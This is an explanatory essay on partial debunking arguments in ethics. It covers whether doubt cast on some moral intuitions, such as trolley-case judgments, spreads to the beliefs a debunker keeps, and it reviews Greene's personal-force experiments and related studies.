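# Partial debunking of moral beliefs: whether doubt about some moral judgments spreads to the rest

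## What a debunking argument is and when it is partial

A debunking argument is meant to undermine a belief by showing that it came from a source that does not respond to the truth. Philosophers have used such arguments against belief in God, beliefs about numbers and colours, the impression that time flows, and morality. Debunking is partial when someone uses such an argument against some moral beliefs but still relies on others. For instance, a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much well-being they produce, may try to explain away the common conviction that nobody may kill one person to save five, but still trust the judgment that five deaths are worse than one. Critics reply that the doubt will soon spread to the judgment about the five deaths as well.

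The basic idea is easiest to see in an example that isn't about morality. In 2006 Richard Joyce, a philosopher who defends scepticism about moral beliefs, asked his readers to imagine two pills, one that makes people believe Napoleon won at Waterloo and one that makes them believe he lost. A man who has gone through life believing that Napoleon lost then discovers that somebody once slipped him the pill for that belief. Joyce concludes that the belief now belongs on "the dubious list" (quoted in Sinclair, *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*).

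The example is useful because Napoleon did lose at Waterloo, so the man's belief is true. The discovery removes his support for that belief, but it gives him no reason to think that Napoleon won, because it concerns what happened to the man rather than what happened in 1815. It is sensible for him to suspend judgment and find a history book.

Epistemologists call this kind of loss, in which new information takes away someone's justification for a belief, "defeat". Kelp, in *The Nature and Normativity of Defeat*, separates two forms of it and credits the distinction to John Pollock. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief false, as when a detective with fingerprint and DNA evidence against a suspect learns that the suspect has a solid alibi. An undercutting defeater removes the support for the belief without giving a reason to think it false. For example, someone sees a surface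 that looks red, then hears that a red lamp is shining on it. The surface may still be red, but a white one would look the same, so its appearance is no longer a good reason to believe that it is red. Joyce's pill is a case of undercutting, and so is every debunking argument that works as its author intends.

Undercutting depends on what the believer has learned. The man may have been perfectly justified before he heard about the pill, and a debunker need not deny this. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, likewise says that debunking arguments in general bear on people who have encountered them. Most philosophers also think that misleading information can defeat justification. If the remark about the red lamp was a lie, a hearer with no reason to suspect this still loses her justification. So a false story about where a moral belief came from could, for a while, undermine its justification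 as much as a true one, provided people had good reason to accept the story.

### The three lines of the argument

Kahane (2011) reduces debunking arguments to two premises and a conclusion in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*. In them, S is any person, p is any proposition S believes, and X is the process that led S to believe p.

- *Causal premise:* X explains S's belief that p.
- *Epistemic premise:* X is an off-track process.
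- *Conclusion:* S's belief that p is unjustified.

The causal premise asks for more than it seems to. Accidents turn up in the history of every belief. If Einstein had been a better musician he might never have taken up physics, and then he would not have believed the theory of relativity, but nobody thinks worse of the theory for that. Kahane therefore requires that the off-track process explain the belief in a way that leaves no room for a process that does track the truth. He also requires that nothing better has taken over since. Suppose the man with the pill became curious about Waterloo, read several histories, and now believes what he does because of them. The pill started the belief but no longer holds it up, and the causal premise fails. (It would not fail if the pill had also controlled which histories he found convincing. Kahane calls that rationalisation rather than justification.)

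Kahane calls a way of forming beliefs "off track" if it does not respond to whether the beliefs are true. Flipping a coin to decide what to believe is a pure example, but an off-track process need not be random. A doting mother believes that whatever her son does is admirable, and would believe it if he did the opposite. Her belief is predictable, but it does not depend on how he behaves.

Showing that a belief has a cause, even an evolutionary one, does not show that the cause is off track. Sinclair compares moral judgment with judgment about middle-sized objects such as boulders. Natural selection presumably gave humans both capacities. It favoured the capacity to judge where boulders are partly because those judgments were correct. On Joyce's account, however, it favoured moral judgment because people who made moral judgments cooperated better, which would hold whether or not the judgments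 were true. The epistemic premise needs this further kind of support, and philosophers disagree about how strict a test a source must fail to count as off track.

Put into the scheme, a well-known partial argument runs as follows. Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and wrong to push a man in front of the trolley to the same effect. Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, suggests that violence at close quarters was around long enough for evolution to give human beings a strong aversion to it, while killing at a distance is too recent to set off any such response. That is the causal premise. The epistemic premise is that selection for this aversion had nothing to do with whether pushing is morally worse than diverting. If both hold, the intuition that pushing is worse gives nobody a justified belief that it is. (A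 moral intuition, in this debate, is a moral judgment that seems true to someone who has not derived it from a theory or principle.)

Kahane points out that people who argue in this way seldom mention that they are assuming objectivism, or moral realism, the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes. They assume it when they complain that a process misses the moral truth. Someone who thinks that values come from human concerns can accept the whole evolutionary story without being troubled by it. Sinclair thinks a debunker needs to assume only that moral judgments can be justified, and some philosophers who reject objectivism agree that they can. He is probably right that debunking can trouble more people than Kahane allows. But it still gives little reason for doubt to someone who holds that her deepest attitudes make her moral judgments true, because on her view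 those attitudes can hardly miss the moral truth.

### Causes and reasons

An obvious objection to debunking arguments is that they commit the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. Kahane gives the example of a medical hypothesis that Karl Marx had hidradenitis suppurativa, an agonising skin disease that can cause self-loathing, and that this led to his theory of alienation. Even if the diagnosis is correct, it would be absurd to reject the theory because of it. Marx gave reasons for his theory, and a critic has to find something wrong with them.

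Kahane accepts this but thinks it doesn't refute debunking arguments. The disease may only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had independent grounds to believe, or it may have led him to look for good grounds, which he then found. In both cases the causal premise is false. Whether a belief could be justified is also a different question from whether a particular person's belief is justified. Good arguments for a theory of alienation might exist even if they played no part in why Marx believed it.

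The complaint also depends on there being reasons to turn to, and in ethics these tend to run out quickly. Someone who is asked why pain is bad in itself is unlikely to have a further principle to offer. It just seems bad to her when she thinks about what pain is like. If a belief rests on intuition alone, an argument that discredits the intuition leaves the belief without support. Debunking therefore does the most damage to the basic convictions at which moral disagreements usually stall, and this is a large part of its appeal to moral philosophers.

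Someone who has lost the intuition against pushing the man might still defend the judgment that pushing him is wrong by appealing to Kant's Categorical Imperative, which forbids, among other things, treating people merely as means. Kahane replies that this independent support works only if belief in the principle does not itself come from the intuitions now under suspicion. Many philosophers arrive at their principles by reflective equilibrium, adjusting principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. A principle that someone adopted because it fitted the discredited intuition cannot then support that intuition. Kahane adds that people normally look for further support because they already have some reason to think a claim true, so it is unclear why anyone would look for it once the intuition is gone.

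### Unjustified, false, and untrue as a class

Showing that a belief is unjustified does not show that it is false. Kahane describes debunking arguments as purely negative. If one succeeds against the belief that p, it does not follow that anybody is justified in believing not-p, and there may be an equally good debunking explanation of why some people believe not-p. A utilitarian who discredits the intuition against pushing the man has removed one piece of evidence that pushing is wrong, but has not shown that it is right.

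An argument that a belief is unjustified needs another premise to show that the belief is probably false. Harvard University's *The Evolutionary Argument for Nihilism* (2022), a lecture handout on an earlier argument of Joyce's, illustrates this with John, who is paranoid about Sally and would believe that she was out to get him whatever she did. His belief is therefore worthless as evidence. But to conclude that Sally is probably *not* out to get him, one also needs to know that people in general, or Sally in particular, are unlikely to be plotting against John. In the moral case, the corresponding premise is that there are unlikely to be any moral demands on what people do. The handout objects that Joyce has to get this premise from a different argument, that moral facts explain nothing. If that argument works, it supports the conclusion without the evolutionary story.

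An error theory, by contrast, denies the truth of a whole class of judgments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*, a moral error theorist thinks that moral judgments aim at truth but systematically fail to reach it, because the world does not contain what would make them true. The usual comparison is with atheism. An atheist thinks that "God loves you" is a real assertion but untrue, because there is no God. Nearly everyone now accepts an error theory about ghosts and, as *Error theory* also notes, about phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

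An error theory typically holds that every claim in some class presupposes something that does not exist, so none of those claims is true, however carefully people formed their beliefs. The class need not include all of morality. For example, someone with a partial error theory might hold that claims about what wrongdoers deserve presuppose a kind of free will that nobody has, and conclude that no such claim is true, while still believing that cruelty is wrong.

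The two kinds of doubt are logically independent in one direction at least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) points out that some moral claims might be true even if nobody can have justified beliefs about which ones. Joyce himself keeps the projects apart. Joyce (2013), in *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals*, regards the modest argument, which aims only at a conclusion about justification, as the most promising, and takes up separately the prospects of reaching an error theory from facts about origins. In his more recent book, as Jaquet (2025), in *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce’s Morality*, reports, the unreliability of moral intuitions is one argument, and the claim that moral facts would require moral responsibility belongs to another. (Jaquet finds neither persuasive.)

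Debunking arguments and error theories can still work together. People resist error theories mostly because certain moral claims seem so plainly true. If a debunking argument succeeds, the fact that these claims seem true no longer counts as evidence for them. Korman calls debunking a powerful supplement to error theory for this reason. The error theorist still needs a separate argument that the claims are untrue.

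### Some beliefs or all of them

Debunking arguments also differ in how many beliefs they target. Cosker-Rowland (2019), in *Local Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, calls an argument global if it is meant to undermine the justification of all ethical beliefs, and local if it is meant to undermine only some of them. Local arguments are also called partial, selective or targeted. People usually use global arguments, such as those developed by Joyce and Sharon Street, to reach conclusions about the nature or standing of morality as a whole. They usually use partial arguments in disputes within morality, where one side hopes to discredit the other side's intuitions and keep its own.

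The proponent of a partial argument therefore tries to undermine one set of beliefs, the targeted beliefs, while she goes on using another, the kept beliefs. Her position is stable only if doubt about the targeted beliefs does not spread to the kept ones. Cosker-Rowland names Kahane, Regina Rini, Folke Tersman and Katia Vavova as philosophers who think that the doubt does spread and that partial arguments therefore fail.

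According to Kahane, evolutionary debunking might undermine none, all or some of our evaluative beliefs. These include moral beliefs and also beliefs about what makes a life go well or what a person has reason to want.

Evolutionary debunking arguments would undermine no evaluative beliefs if evolution did not explain any of them, or if it had shaped human beings to track the evaluative truth. Kahane finds both ideas implausible. The arguments would also undermine none if objectivism were false. In any of these cases, the utilitarian's argument against the intuition about pushing fails, like everyone else's. If debunking arguments undermine all evaluative beliefs, her argument succeeds but also undermines her utilitarianism, since she has no justified belief left about why deaths or suffering matter.

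So she needs the answer to be "some". Kahane calls this a precarious assumption, because nobody has yet shown that the partial arguments can avoid collapsing into the global one. He also expects that "some" would turn out to mean very many, including beliefs as basic as the badness of pain, and that whatever survived would look far stranger than utilitarianism. This prediction is specific to evolution and depends on how much of human valuing evolution explains. A source that explains less might cast doubt on fewer beliefs. For example, the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer has suggested that common views about suicide and voluntary euthanasia may be a legacy of two thousand years of Christian dominance, which is less likely than natural selection to explain the belief that pain is bad. The choice between none, all and some arises for any source, but the answer may differ from one source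 to another.

Doubt can spread to the beliefs a debunker wants to keep in several ways. The most obvious is through a shared source. If natural selection produced the aversion to pushing a man off a bridge, it may just as well have produced concern for the five people on the track. Doubt can also spread through the epistemic premise, when a debunker defends it with a rule so strict that hardly any moral belief could satisfy it. It can also spread to the moral judgments the debunker relies on. To argue that selection for an aversion to close-range violence misses the moral truth, she will probably assume that distance makes no moral difference, and that judgment may be no better supported than the intuition she is attacking. In a partial error theory, doubt can spread through a shared presupposition. If blame and obligation require the same free will that desert does, then rejecting desert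 for lack of free will means rejecting them too.

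## Choosing which moral beliefs to target

How far doubt spreads depends partly on how the debunker describes the beliefs she is attacking. If she describes them too broadly, she also attacks beliefs that she relies on herself or that other people hold for good reasons. In the best-known partial arguments, the targets are beliefs about two imaginary cases involving a runaway trolley.

### The trolley cases

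In the switch case, a trolley is heading toward five people, and someone can save them by throwing a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a footbridge onto the track, where his body will stop the trolley but he will die. Most people would allow throwing the switch but forbid pushing the stranger.

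Philosophers have mostly assumed that both verdicts are right and looked for a principle that explains the difference. One candidate, with roots in Kant and Aquinas, is that it is wrong to harm someone as a means of helping others. Pushing the stranger off the footbridge uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas the plan to turn the trolley would work even better if nobody were on the side track. But in Judith Jarvis Thomson's loop case, the side track rejoins the main one before it reaches the five, so the trolley would still kill them if the body of the person on the loop didn't stop it. Turning the trolley now uses him as a means, and most people still accept it. Greene, in *The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul*, thinks that none of the proposed principles has been very successful, and suggests asking what makes people respond to the cases so differently.

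### Singer and Greene against deontological intuitions

In 2005 Singer took up Greene's idea that people evolved an aversion to violence at close quarters but not to killing at a distance. As Cosker-Rowland presents the argument, people evolved this way because they long lived in small groups, where they could only do violence to each other by means such as hitting, pushing or strangling. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. He targets the intuition that pushing the stranger is wrong, along with other deontological intuitions that come from the same kind of response.

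He keeps the judgments that it is bad if a person is killed and that one death is less of a tragedy than five. In his view these do not come from humanity's evolutionary past, because minding the deaths of strangers would not have helped anyone to reproduce. He suggests that they are closer to rational insights than to gut reactions. He needs some such defence, since he also concludes that moral philosophers should stop testing theories against common intuitions, and a critic could otherwise apply the same rule to his judgment about the five. (Whether the defence works is the point on which his critics press hardest.)

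Greene targets a larger group of moral judgments, those he calls deontological. He counts a judgment as deontological if it favours a characteristically deontological conclusion, such as "It's wrong despite the benefits", whoever makes it and for whatever reason. By the same standard, Thomson, a deontologist, makes a characteristically consequentialist judgment when she says the trolley may be turned in the switch case. Greene hypothesizes that deontological judgments mostly come from quick, alarm-like emotions, while consequentialist ones come from a slower weighing of good and bad consequences. He supports this with brain scans and response times.

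Greene extends this well beyond trolleys. Most people think they must save a child drowning in front of them but may ignore starving children on the other side of the world. He suggests that this is because human beings evolved in conditions where nobody could interact with people so far away, so distant suffering doesn't trigger the same emotional response. He finds it suspicious that philosophers have built elaborate theories of rights and duties whose conclusions match people's existing emotional reactions. He compares these philosophers to a friend who explains her opinion of every man she dates by his wit, charm or selfishness, but likes all the men over six foot four and none of the shorter ones. We can tell that she is rationalising without examining each of her reasons.

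Greene does not think that consequentialist principles are true, but he keeps them because he regards them as the best available standard for public decisions. This makes it harder to say what he would lose if doubt spread to them. An argument that nobody is justified in believing that consequentialism is true would not contradict him, although he would still need a reason for calling it the best standard.

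### De Lazari-Radek and Singer against egoism and partiality

Singer's later argument, made with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, targets rational egoism, the view that people have reason to pursue only their own good. Henry Sidgwick, the nineteenth-century utilitarian, found this view as credible as the principle that people should promote everyone's good impartially. He called this conflict the dualism of practical reason, and he ended his main book in despair over it. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that evolutionary considerations resolve the conflict in favour of impartiality.

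They target the judgments that a person has more reason to help her own children than to help strangers just because they are her children, and more reason to further her own interests just because they are hers. These judgments allegedly come from selection for reproductive success. Parents who favoured their children had more children who survived to reproduce, and people who favoured themselves did not sacrifice their lives for strangers.

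They keep the belief in universal benevolence. Davies (2015), in an unpublished paper, explains how Sidgwick derived it from two claims he thought self-evident. One is that no individual's good is more important than anyone else's "from the point of view … of the Universe". The other is that a rational being is bound to aim at good generally, not merely at a part of it. Together these claims are supposed to imply that each person is morally bound to regard anyone else's good as much as her own, unless that good is smaller, less certain or harder to bring about.

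De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend this belief in two ways. First, they argue that selection would not have favoured it directly, because someone who fully lived by it would give no extra weight to her own survival or her relatives'. Second, they explain how people came to grasp it. A general capacity for reasoning helped people survive, and it also lets them understand Fermat's last theorem, though believing the theorem never helped anybody survive. They think the same capacity lets people see that Sidgwick's claims are true. Davies finds this vague, because nobody infers the two claims from anything else and it remains unclear how people "see" them through reason. He thinks the case's main strength is that evolution seems unable to explain universal benevolence.

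Their choice of target has drawn more than one complaint. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, separates three beliefs about self-interest. The first is that people have some reason to promote their own good. Hardly anyone denies this, and universal benevolence implies it, since each person's good counts along with everybody else's. The second is that people may give priority to themselves and their families. Many people believe this, and evolution plausibly explains why. The third is rational egoism, the much stronger view that nobody else's good in itself gives a person any reason to act. Straightforward egoists would probably have done badly in the close-knit communities of early humans, so evolution may better explain why most people reject egoism than why a few philosophers accept it.

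Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, also argues that selection favours concern for kin with some bias towards oneself, rather than pure egoism or pure impartiality. He concludes that egoism is at least as safe from this kind of debunking as universal benevolence. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that furthering one's own interests normally raises one's evolutionary fitness, whereas impartial benevolence towards strangers does not.

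The reply is good evidence for an evolved bias towards oneself, but weaker evidence about egoism, because a devoted parent has the same bias without being an egoist. The argument therefore works best against the belief that oneself and one's family take priority. It might still undermine the belief of an egoist who finds her principle obvious only because of the bias. Crisp himself has become more suspicious of self-interest. When he imagines two outcomes that differ only in whether he or another innocent person does better, he is more willing to explain away his preference for himself than his conviction, in another case, that more happiness is better than less.

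### Retribution, animals and the legacy of Christianity

Retributivists believe that wrongdoers should be punished even if no good comes of it. Greene traces this belief to emotions that evolved because punishing cheats kept cooperation stable. Selection gave people a direct taste for punishing, which operates even where punishment does no good. This is simpler than a desire for the benefits of cooperation combined with the ability to see that punishment often secures them. Greene thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if this taste also matched a truth about what wrongdoers deserve. He keeps the view that punishment should depend on its consequences, but he does not infer it from the evolutionary story, since what is good for spreading genes need not be good in any other way.

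The philosopher Isaac Wiegman similarly argues that if anger evolved to make people value retaliation because retaliation had useful biological effects, then the intuitions anger produces are poor evidence that punishment has value apart from its effects. His target is narrower than Greene's, which is deontological judgments as a class. Kelly (2016), in *Moral Cheesecake, Evolved Psychology, and the Debunking Impulse*, counts Wiegman's work among many recent studies of whether a single emotion, such as disgust or jealousy, is a good guide in moral matters.

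Debunking arguments can also cite non-evolutionary sources. Jaquet has argued against speciesism, here the belief that human interests matter much more than the similar interests of other animals. Most people eat meat but also think it is wrong to harm animals needlessly. They can ease the discomfort of this conflict by deciding that animals don't matter very much. That motive has nothing to do with whether animals matter. But it doesn't discredit the conviction that needless harm to animals is wrong, because that conviction helps cause the discomfort.

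Other debunkers appeal to history. Singer suggests that common views about suicide, abortion and voluntary euthanasia are a legacy of Christianity, to explain why they persist among people who no longer accept the religion's authority. But Nietzsche had already used Christian influence to argue against altruism. As Kahane recounts, he traced Judeo-Christian "slave morality" to the resentment of the weak towards the strong. That morality prizes the selfless concern for others on which utilitarians build. Folke Tersman, a critic of partial debunking, likewise suggests that Christian ethics may have shaped impartial utilitarian concern. Kahane regards both Singer's and Nietzsche's histories as sketchy speculation. Even if both are accurate, Christian influence alone does not determine which beliefs to target. A debunker who wants to discredit the prohibition on suicide but keep concern for strangers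 has to say which part of Christian ethics is at fault, perhaps the doctrine that only God may end a life.

Some philosophers have attacked only one kind of evidence for a belief. Derek Parfit thought it irrational to prefer a great pain in the past to a lesser pain in the future, and noticed that evolution could explain why everyone has this preference. He concluded only that the preference isn't shown to be justified by the fact that everyone has it. Kahane thinks this is too cautious when a belief is supported only by intuition. Philosophers also agree that Robert Nozick's "experience machine", which would give people any pleasant experiences they liked, refutes hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Tim Mulgan's explanation is that many undergraduates find the example unconvincing, and few of them become philosophers. If he is right, the agreement is weak evidence against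 hedonism, but a philosopher who has a separate argument against hedonism can keep it.

### Defining the target by content or by process

A debunker can define her target by content, such as "beliefs about harm" or "deontological judgments", or by the process that led people to the beliefs. Defining it by content is easier because she does not have to find out why anyone holds the belief. But she may then condemn a belief that some people hold on good grounds.

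Cosker-Rowland argues for defining targets by process, with an example about virtual reality therapy for anxiety disorders. Blake, who knows nothing about the therapy, takes part in an experiment. She watches a short video, reads some data and finds the case for the therapy compelling. At home she finds an email from the experimenters. Half the participants saw a video with subliminal cues that primed them to read the data as favourable, and everyone in that half came to believe that the therapy works. The experimenters cannot tell her which half she was in. Blake is no longer justified in her belief, even if she was lucky and saw the harmless video. (Cosker-Rowland also uses the case to support a general rule about when a source undermines a belief.)

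Alice has never heard of Blake or the experiment. She has read all the evidence about the therapy and concluded that it works. Her belief has the same content as Blake's, so an attack on "the belief that virtual reality therapy works" would cover both beliefs. Yet the email gives no reason to doubt Alice's belief, because the experiment had no part in producing it.

People's reasons for holding a belief matter in the same way. In another of Cosker-Rowland's examples, Alex and Beth both believe that some moral claims are true. Alex believes this because she thinks it is wrong to push the man off the footbridge, which would make at least one moral claim true. Beth believes it because she thinks "murder is wrong" is true by definition. If Singer's argument succeeds, Alex loses her justification. Beth's argument may be bad, but an account of the evolution of close-range violence doesn't undermine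 it.

Greene's definition of deontological judgments runs into this difficulty. He grants that somebody could reach such a judgment by working out what Kant's Categorical Imperative forbids, without any alarm going off. Kant seems to have done so when he held that it would be wrong to lie to a would-be murderer about where a friend is hiding. Most people feel strongly that lying would be right, and modern Kantians find Kant's verdict embarrassing. The verdict may well be mistaken, but an alarm against violence doesn't explain it. Likewise, a wish to feel better about eating meat doesn't explain the speciesism of a lifelong vegetarian who thinks that human beings matter more than other animals.

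Legal theory provides an example of the repair. Greene has also attacked belief in rights, because he thinks people construct rights to justify their intuitions. Bublitz (2021), in *Rights as Rationalizations?*, narrows the premise that arguments for rights are rationalisations to the claim that *some* arguments are, when they defend rights that good consequences alone could not justify. One such right is the right not to be tortured, even when torture might reveal where a bomb is. Suppose that one judge recoils from torture and then builds a case for the right around that reaction, while another considers whether the right could be justified to those who would have to respect it and whether it would hold up across many different cases. Bublitz's argument casts doubt on the first judge's belief but not the second's. He admits that it is hard to know whether any human right will turn out to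 rest only on rationalisation.

This restraint makes the debunker's task harder, because debunkers usually want to discredit a doctrine and not just some of the people who believe it. Someone who hopes to show that utilitarianism is better supported than deontology must now argue that the suspect process accounts for most of deontology's support. She can include reasoned defences in that share if their proponents accepted the principle they defend because it fitted the discredited intuitions, as Kahane argued about the Categorical Imperative. But she has to show this for each defence.

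The debunker must also describe the process at a sensible level of detail. Kelly proposes that if a psychological mechanism is defective and we can identify the intuitions it influences, we should discount them as far as we can. He doesn't say how to tell one mechanism from another, but a debunker eventually has to. "Natural selection" is too broad, because it may cover nearly everything she believes. "Whatever makes people object to pushing the stranger" is too narrow, because it only restates the belief. "Alarm at violence done at close quarters" is more useful, because an investigator could check whether a particular person felt it, whatever that person's verdict on the footbridge case.

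### Writing the argument down

Content is still a good place for the debunker to start. She can use it to pick out the judgments she finds suspicious. She can then identify the process she thinks produced them and list the beliefs she intends to keep. Cosker-Rowland requires a separate premise about the beliefs she keeps: there is no good reason to trace them to a process that would have produced them whether or not they were true. The debunker doesn't have to prove that they come from a reliable source.

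The form below states the narrower claim that the kept beliefs do not come from the source named in the argument. The entry for Singer's target adds the restriction to a process to his own wording.

| Part of the argument | What to fill in | Singer's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The judgments under attack, and the basis on which people hold them | The judgment that it is wrong to push the stranger off the footbridge, in people who make it because close-range violence alarms them |
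| Source | The process that supposedly produces the target, and why it misses the moral truth | Selection for an immediate aversion to hitting, pushing and strangling, in groups where nobody could kill by throwing a switch; how long a way of killing has existed makes no moral difference |
| Kept beliefs | The moral beliefs on which the debunker goes on relying | It is bad if a person is killed, and one death is less of a tragedy than five |
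| Claim that the kept beliefs lack that source | Why there is no good reason to think that the same process produced them | Concern for strangers as such would not have helped anyone to reproduce, so selection would not have favoured it |

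## Showing that the suspect source produces the beliefs

After choosing a target and naming a source, a debunker still has to show that the source produces the targeted beliefs. Kahane's causal premise requires that the process that doesn't track the truth leave no room for one that does. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, state the requirement in a more measurable form: the suspect process has to be the main basis of the belief. If it is only one of several influences and the others are respectable, people who learn about it may have to lower their confidence in the belief, but they can keep it.

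A debunker needs to know how much the suspect source contributes to a moral belief. Suppose a woman objects to pushing a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley, partly because violence at close quarters alarms her and partly because she thinks nobody may use another person's body that way. If the alarm accounts for a tenth of her objection, she can discount it and still object. She can't do that if the alarm accounts for nearly all of her objection and she came up with the principle afterwards. Most experiments measure the contribution only indirectly, by changing one feature of a case and recording how far the average answer moves.

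Experiments alone cannot settle the premise either. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* compares ethics with mathematics, where an explanation of competent beliefs would be incomplete if it cited only causes that science can detect and left out people's recognition of good reasons. The same may hold for moral beliefs if there are moral reasons that people can recognise. An experimenter can discover that people respond to some feature of a case, but cannot establish by experiment alone whether that feature is a moral reason.

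### Greene's brain scans

In 2001 Greene and four colleagues published two brain-imaging experiments with nine participants each. The participants answered dilemmas, including twenty-one that the researchers classed as "personal", such as the footbridge case, and nineteen classed as "impersonal", such as the switch case. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas. People who approved of the harm in a personal dilemma also took longer to answer than people who rejected it. Greene took the delay as a sign that the people who approved were overriding an emotional response.

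McGuire and three colleagues later reanalysed the response times dilemma by dilemma. They found that the delay came from a small number of personal dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the harm, and it disappeared without them. Greene (2009), in *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, replied that these critics had ignored newer behavioural studies and dismissed a newer scanning study, three patient studies and an experiment that manipulated emotion. He also accused them of conflating his dual-process theory, a hypothesis about alarm-like emotions, with the distinction between personal and impersonal harm. That distinction concerns what sets those emotions off and could be wrong even if the theory is right.

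Singer has to show both that alarm produces the objection to pushing and that this alarm responds to a kind of violence that existed in the distant past. These claims are independent, so evidence of an emotional response with an unknown trigger would support only the first.

The patient studies are more useful to a debunker than the scans are, because a scan shows which brain areas are active during a judgment but not whether they produce it. In one of these studies, patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex gave more utilitarian judgments than other people, which suggests that some process in that region normally makes people less willing to sacrifice one person for several. (Selim Berker thinks the brain data do no work in the argument anyway.)

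Other findings fit the theory badly. *To beckon or not to beckon* (McHugh, Francis and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which deliberation supported rejecting the sacrifice, and others in which feelings supported accepting it. A debunker therefore has to show that emotion produces the objections to pushing, and even if she shows this for some of them, she can't assume that reasoning produces the approval she wants to keep.

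### Pushing, poles and trapdoors

Greene later replaced the loose idea of "personal" harm with the more precise idea of personal force. *Pushing Moral Buttons* (Greene, Cushman and colleagues, 2009) defines this as force that the agent's muscles generate and that acts directly on the victim. Pushing someone with one's hands or a pole involves personal force, but shooting him or releasing a lever to drop a weight on him doesn't, because an explosion or gravity supplies the force.

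In the first experiment, 468 people in New York and Boston each read one of four versions of the footbridge case and rated the act on a nine-point scale of moral acceptability. A bystander called Joe pushes a workman with his hands, pushes him with a pole, opens a trapdoor under him with a nearby switch, or opens it with a switch some way off. People rated the two trapdoor versions, which differ only in distance, about the same. There was also no significant difference between hands and pole, which differ only in touch. But people rated pushing with the pole as less acceptable than using the nearby switch, with an effect size, *d*, of 0.40. This is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers, and psychologists usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who read about the nearby switch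 would be the more approving roughly six times in ten, compared with five in ten if force made no difference.

Another 91 people judged a man who saves five drowning swimmers by making a passenger who can't swim fall off an overloaded speedboat. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 2.28 when he pushed the passenger with his hands, 2.33 when he used an oar, and 3.3 when he accelerated so that the passenger tumbled off the back. The effect of force was larger here, at 0.69. People condemned the act less when it involved no personal force, but on average they still condemned it, since 3.3 is below 4, the point that the researchers had labelled "permissible".

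In a further experiment, with 366 people, Joe can save the five only by crossing a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and another man is in the way. Some people read that Joe runs across and, as a side effect, knocks the man to his death. They found this about as acceptable as turning the trolley in the loop case, where Joe uses no personal force. Others read that Joe deliberately pushes the man aside, and they found this significantly less acceptable. Personal force therefore mattered only when Joe used it intentionally. Greene and colleagues also reanalysed nineteen dilemmas from an older study and again found that force mattered only when the harm was a means to the goal. In those dilemmas, however, intention also made some difference without force.

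*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated the work in 45 countries. The team collected answers from 27,502 people but excluded 80.6% from the main analysis, often because they already knew this kind of dilemma. That left 1,569 people for the trolley test of personal force. Force lowered the acceptability rating by 0.59 points in the Western group of countries (effect size 0.29), 0.85 in the Eastern group (0.38) and 1.10 in the Southern group (0.51). The result held when the team included the people who knew the dilemmas.

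The team was less certain that force matters more when the harm is intended. It used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data, and counted anything above 10 as strong evidence. The Bayes factor was more than a hundred billion for the Western countries, but only 9.4 for the Southern countries and 0.6 for the Eastern ones, which is inconclusive. *Effects of personal force and physical contact on moral decision-making* (Lynds and Mackinnon, 2024) tested 268 people and partially replicated the original experiments on force and contact, again finding lower ratings when the agent used personal force.

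So personal force affects these judgments, but it is much less clear where the effect comes from. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, gathered 70,000 responses to three dilemmas and found the same ordering of the dilemmas in every country, although people in some countries were much readier to accept a sacrifice than people in others. We would expect a universal ordering if the response evolved. But *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025) points out that Awad and colleagues had no supporting evidence when they attributed the ordering to basic cognitive processes and not to cultural norms. All cultures regulate violence between people, so similar norms might have produced it.

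It is also unclear how personal force affects a person's judgment. *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* explains that lower ratings could mean that force strengthens the objection to harming, that it reduces the weight given to the lives saved, or both. Greene's account of alarm predicts the first.

Some cases suggest that people are responding to something besides personal force. The philosopher Peter Railton imagined a bystander who can save five workers by waving them off the track, although a sixth man will see the wave and step in front of the trolley. In a second case, the bystander beckons a large man onto the track so that his body will stop the trolley. Neither act involves personal force, but Railton's respondents accepted the wave and rejected the beckoning. He also asked how they would feel if their roommate had done it.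 For a roommate who beckoned, 79% said they would have less trust, almost the same share as for one who pushed a man off the footbridge. For a roommate who waved, 68% said their trust would not change.

McHugh and colleagues found a confound in Railton's study and ran a more careful version with larger samples. Participants responded both to personal force and to whether the harm was a means or a side effect. If people object to pushing partly because they think it uses the victim, or reveals something bad about the person who does it, then they are still responding to some considerations that might be morally relevant, despite the alarm.

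### Disgust, wording and order

Kelly makes a similar argument about disgust. Disgust evolved to protect people from infection, and since missing a germ is worse than avoiding a clean object, it produces many false alarms. He concludes that moral beliefs driven mainly by disgust are unjustified. Psychologists have tested disgust's influence by making people feel disgust unrelated to the case they are judging, for instance by exposing them to a foul smell. Landy and Goodwin combined fifty such experiments in 2015 and found an average effect size of only 0.11. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, no significant effect remained.

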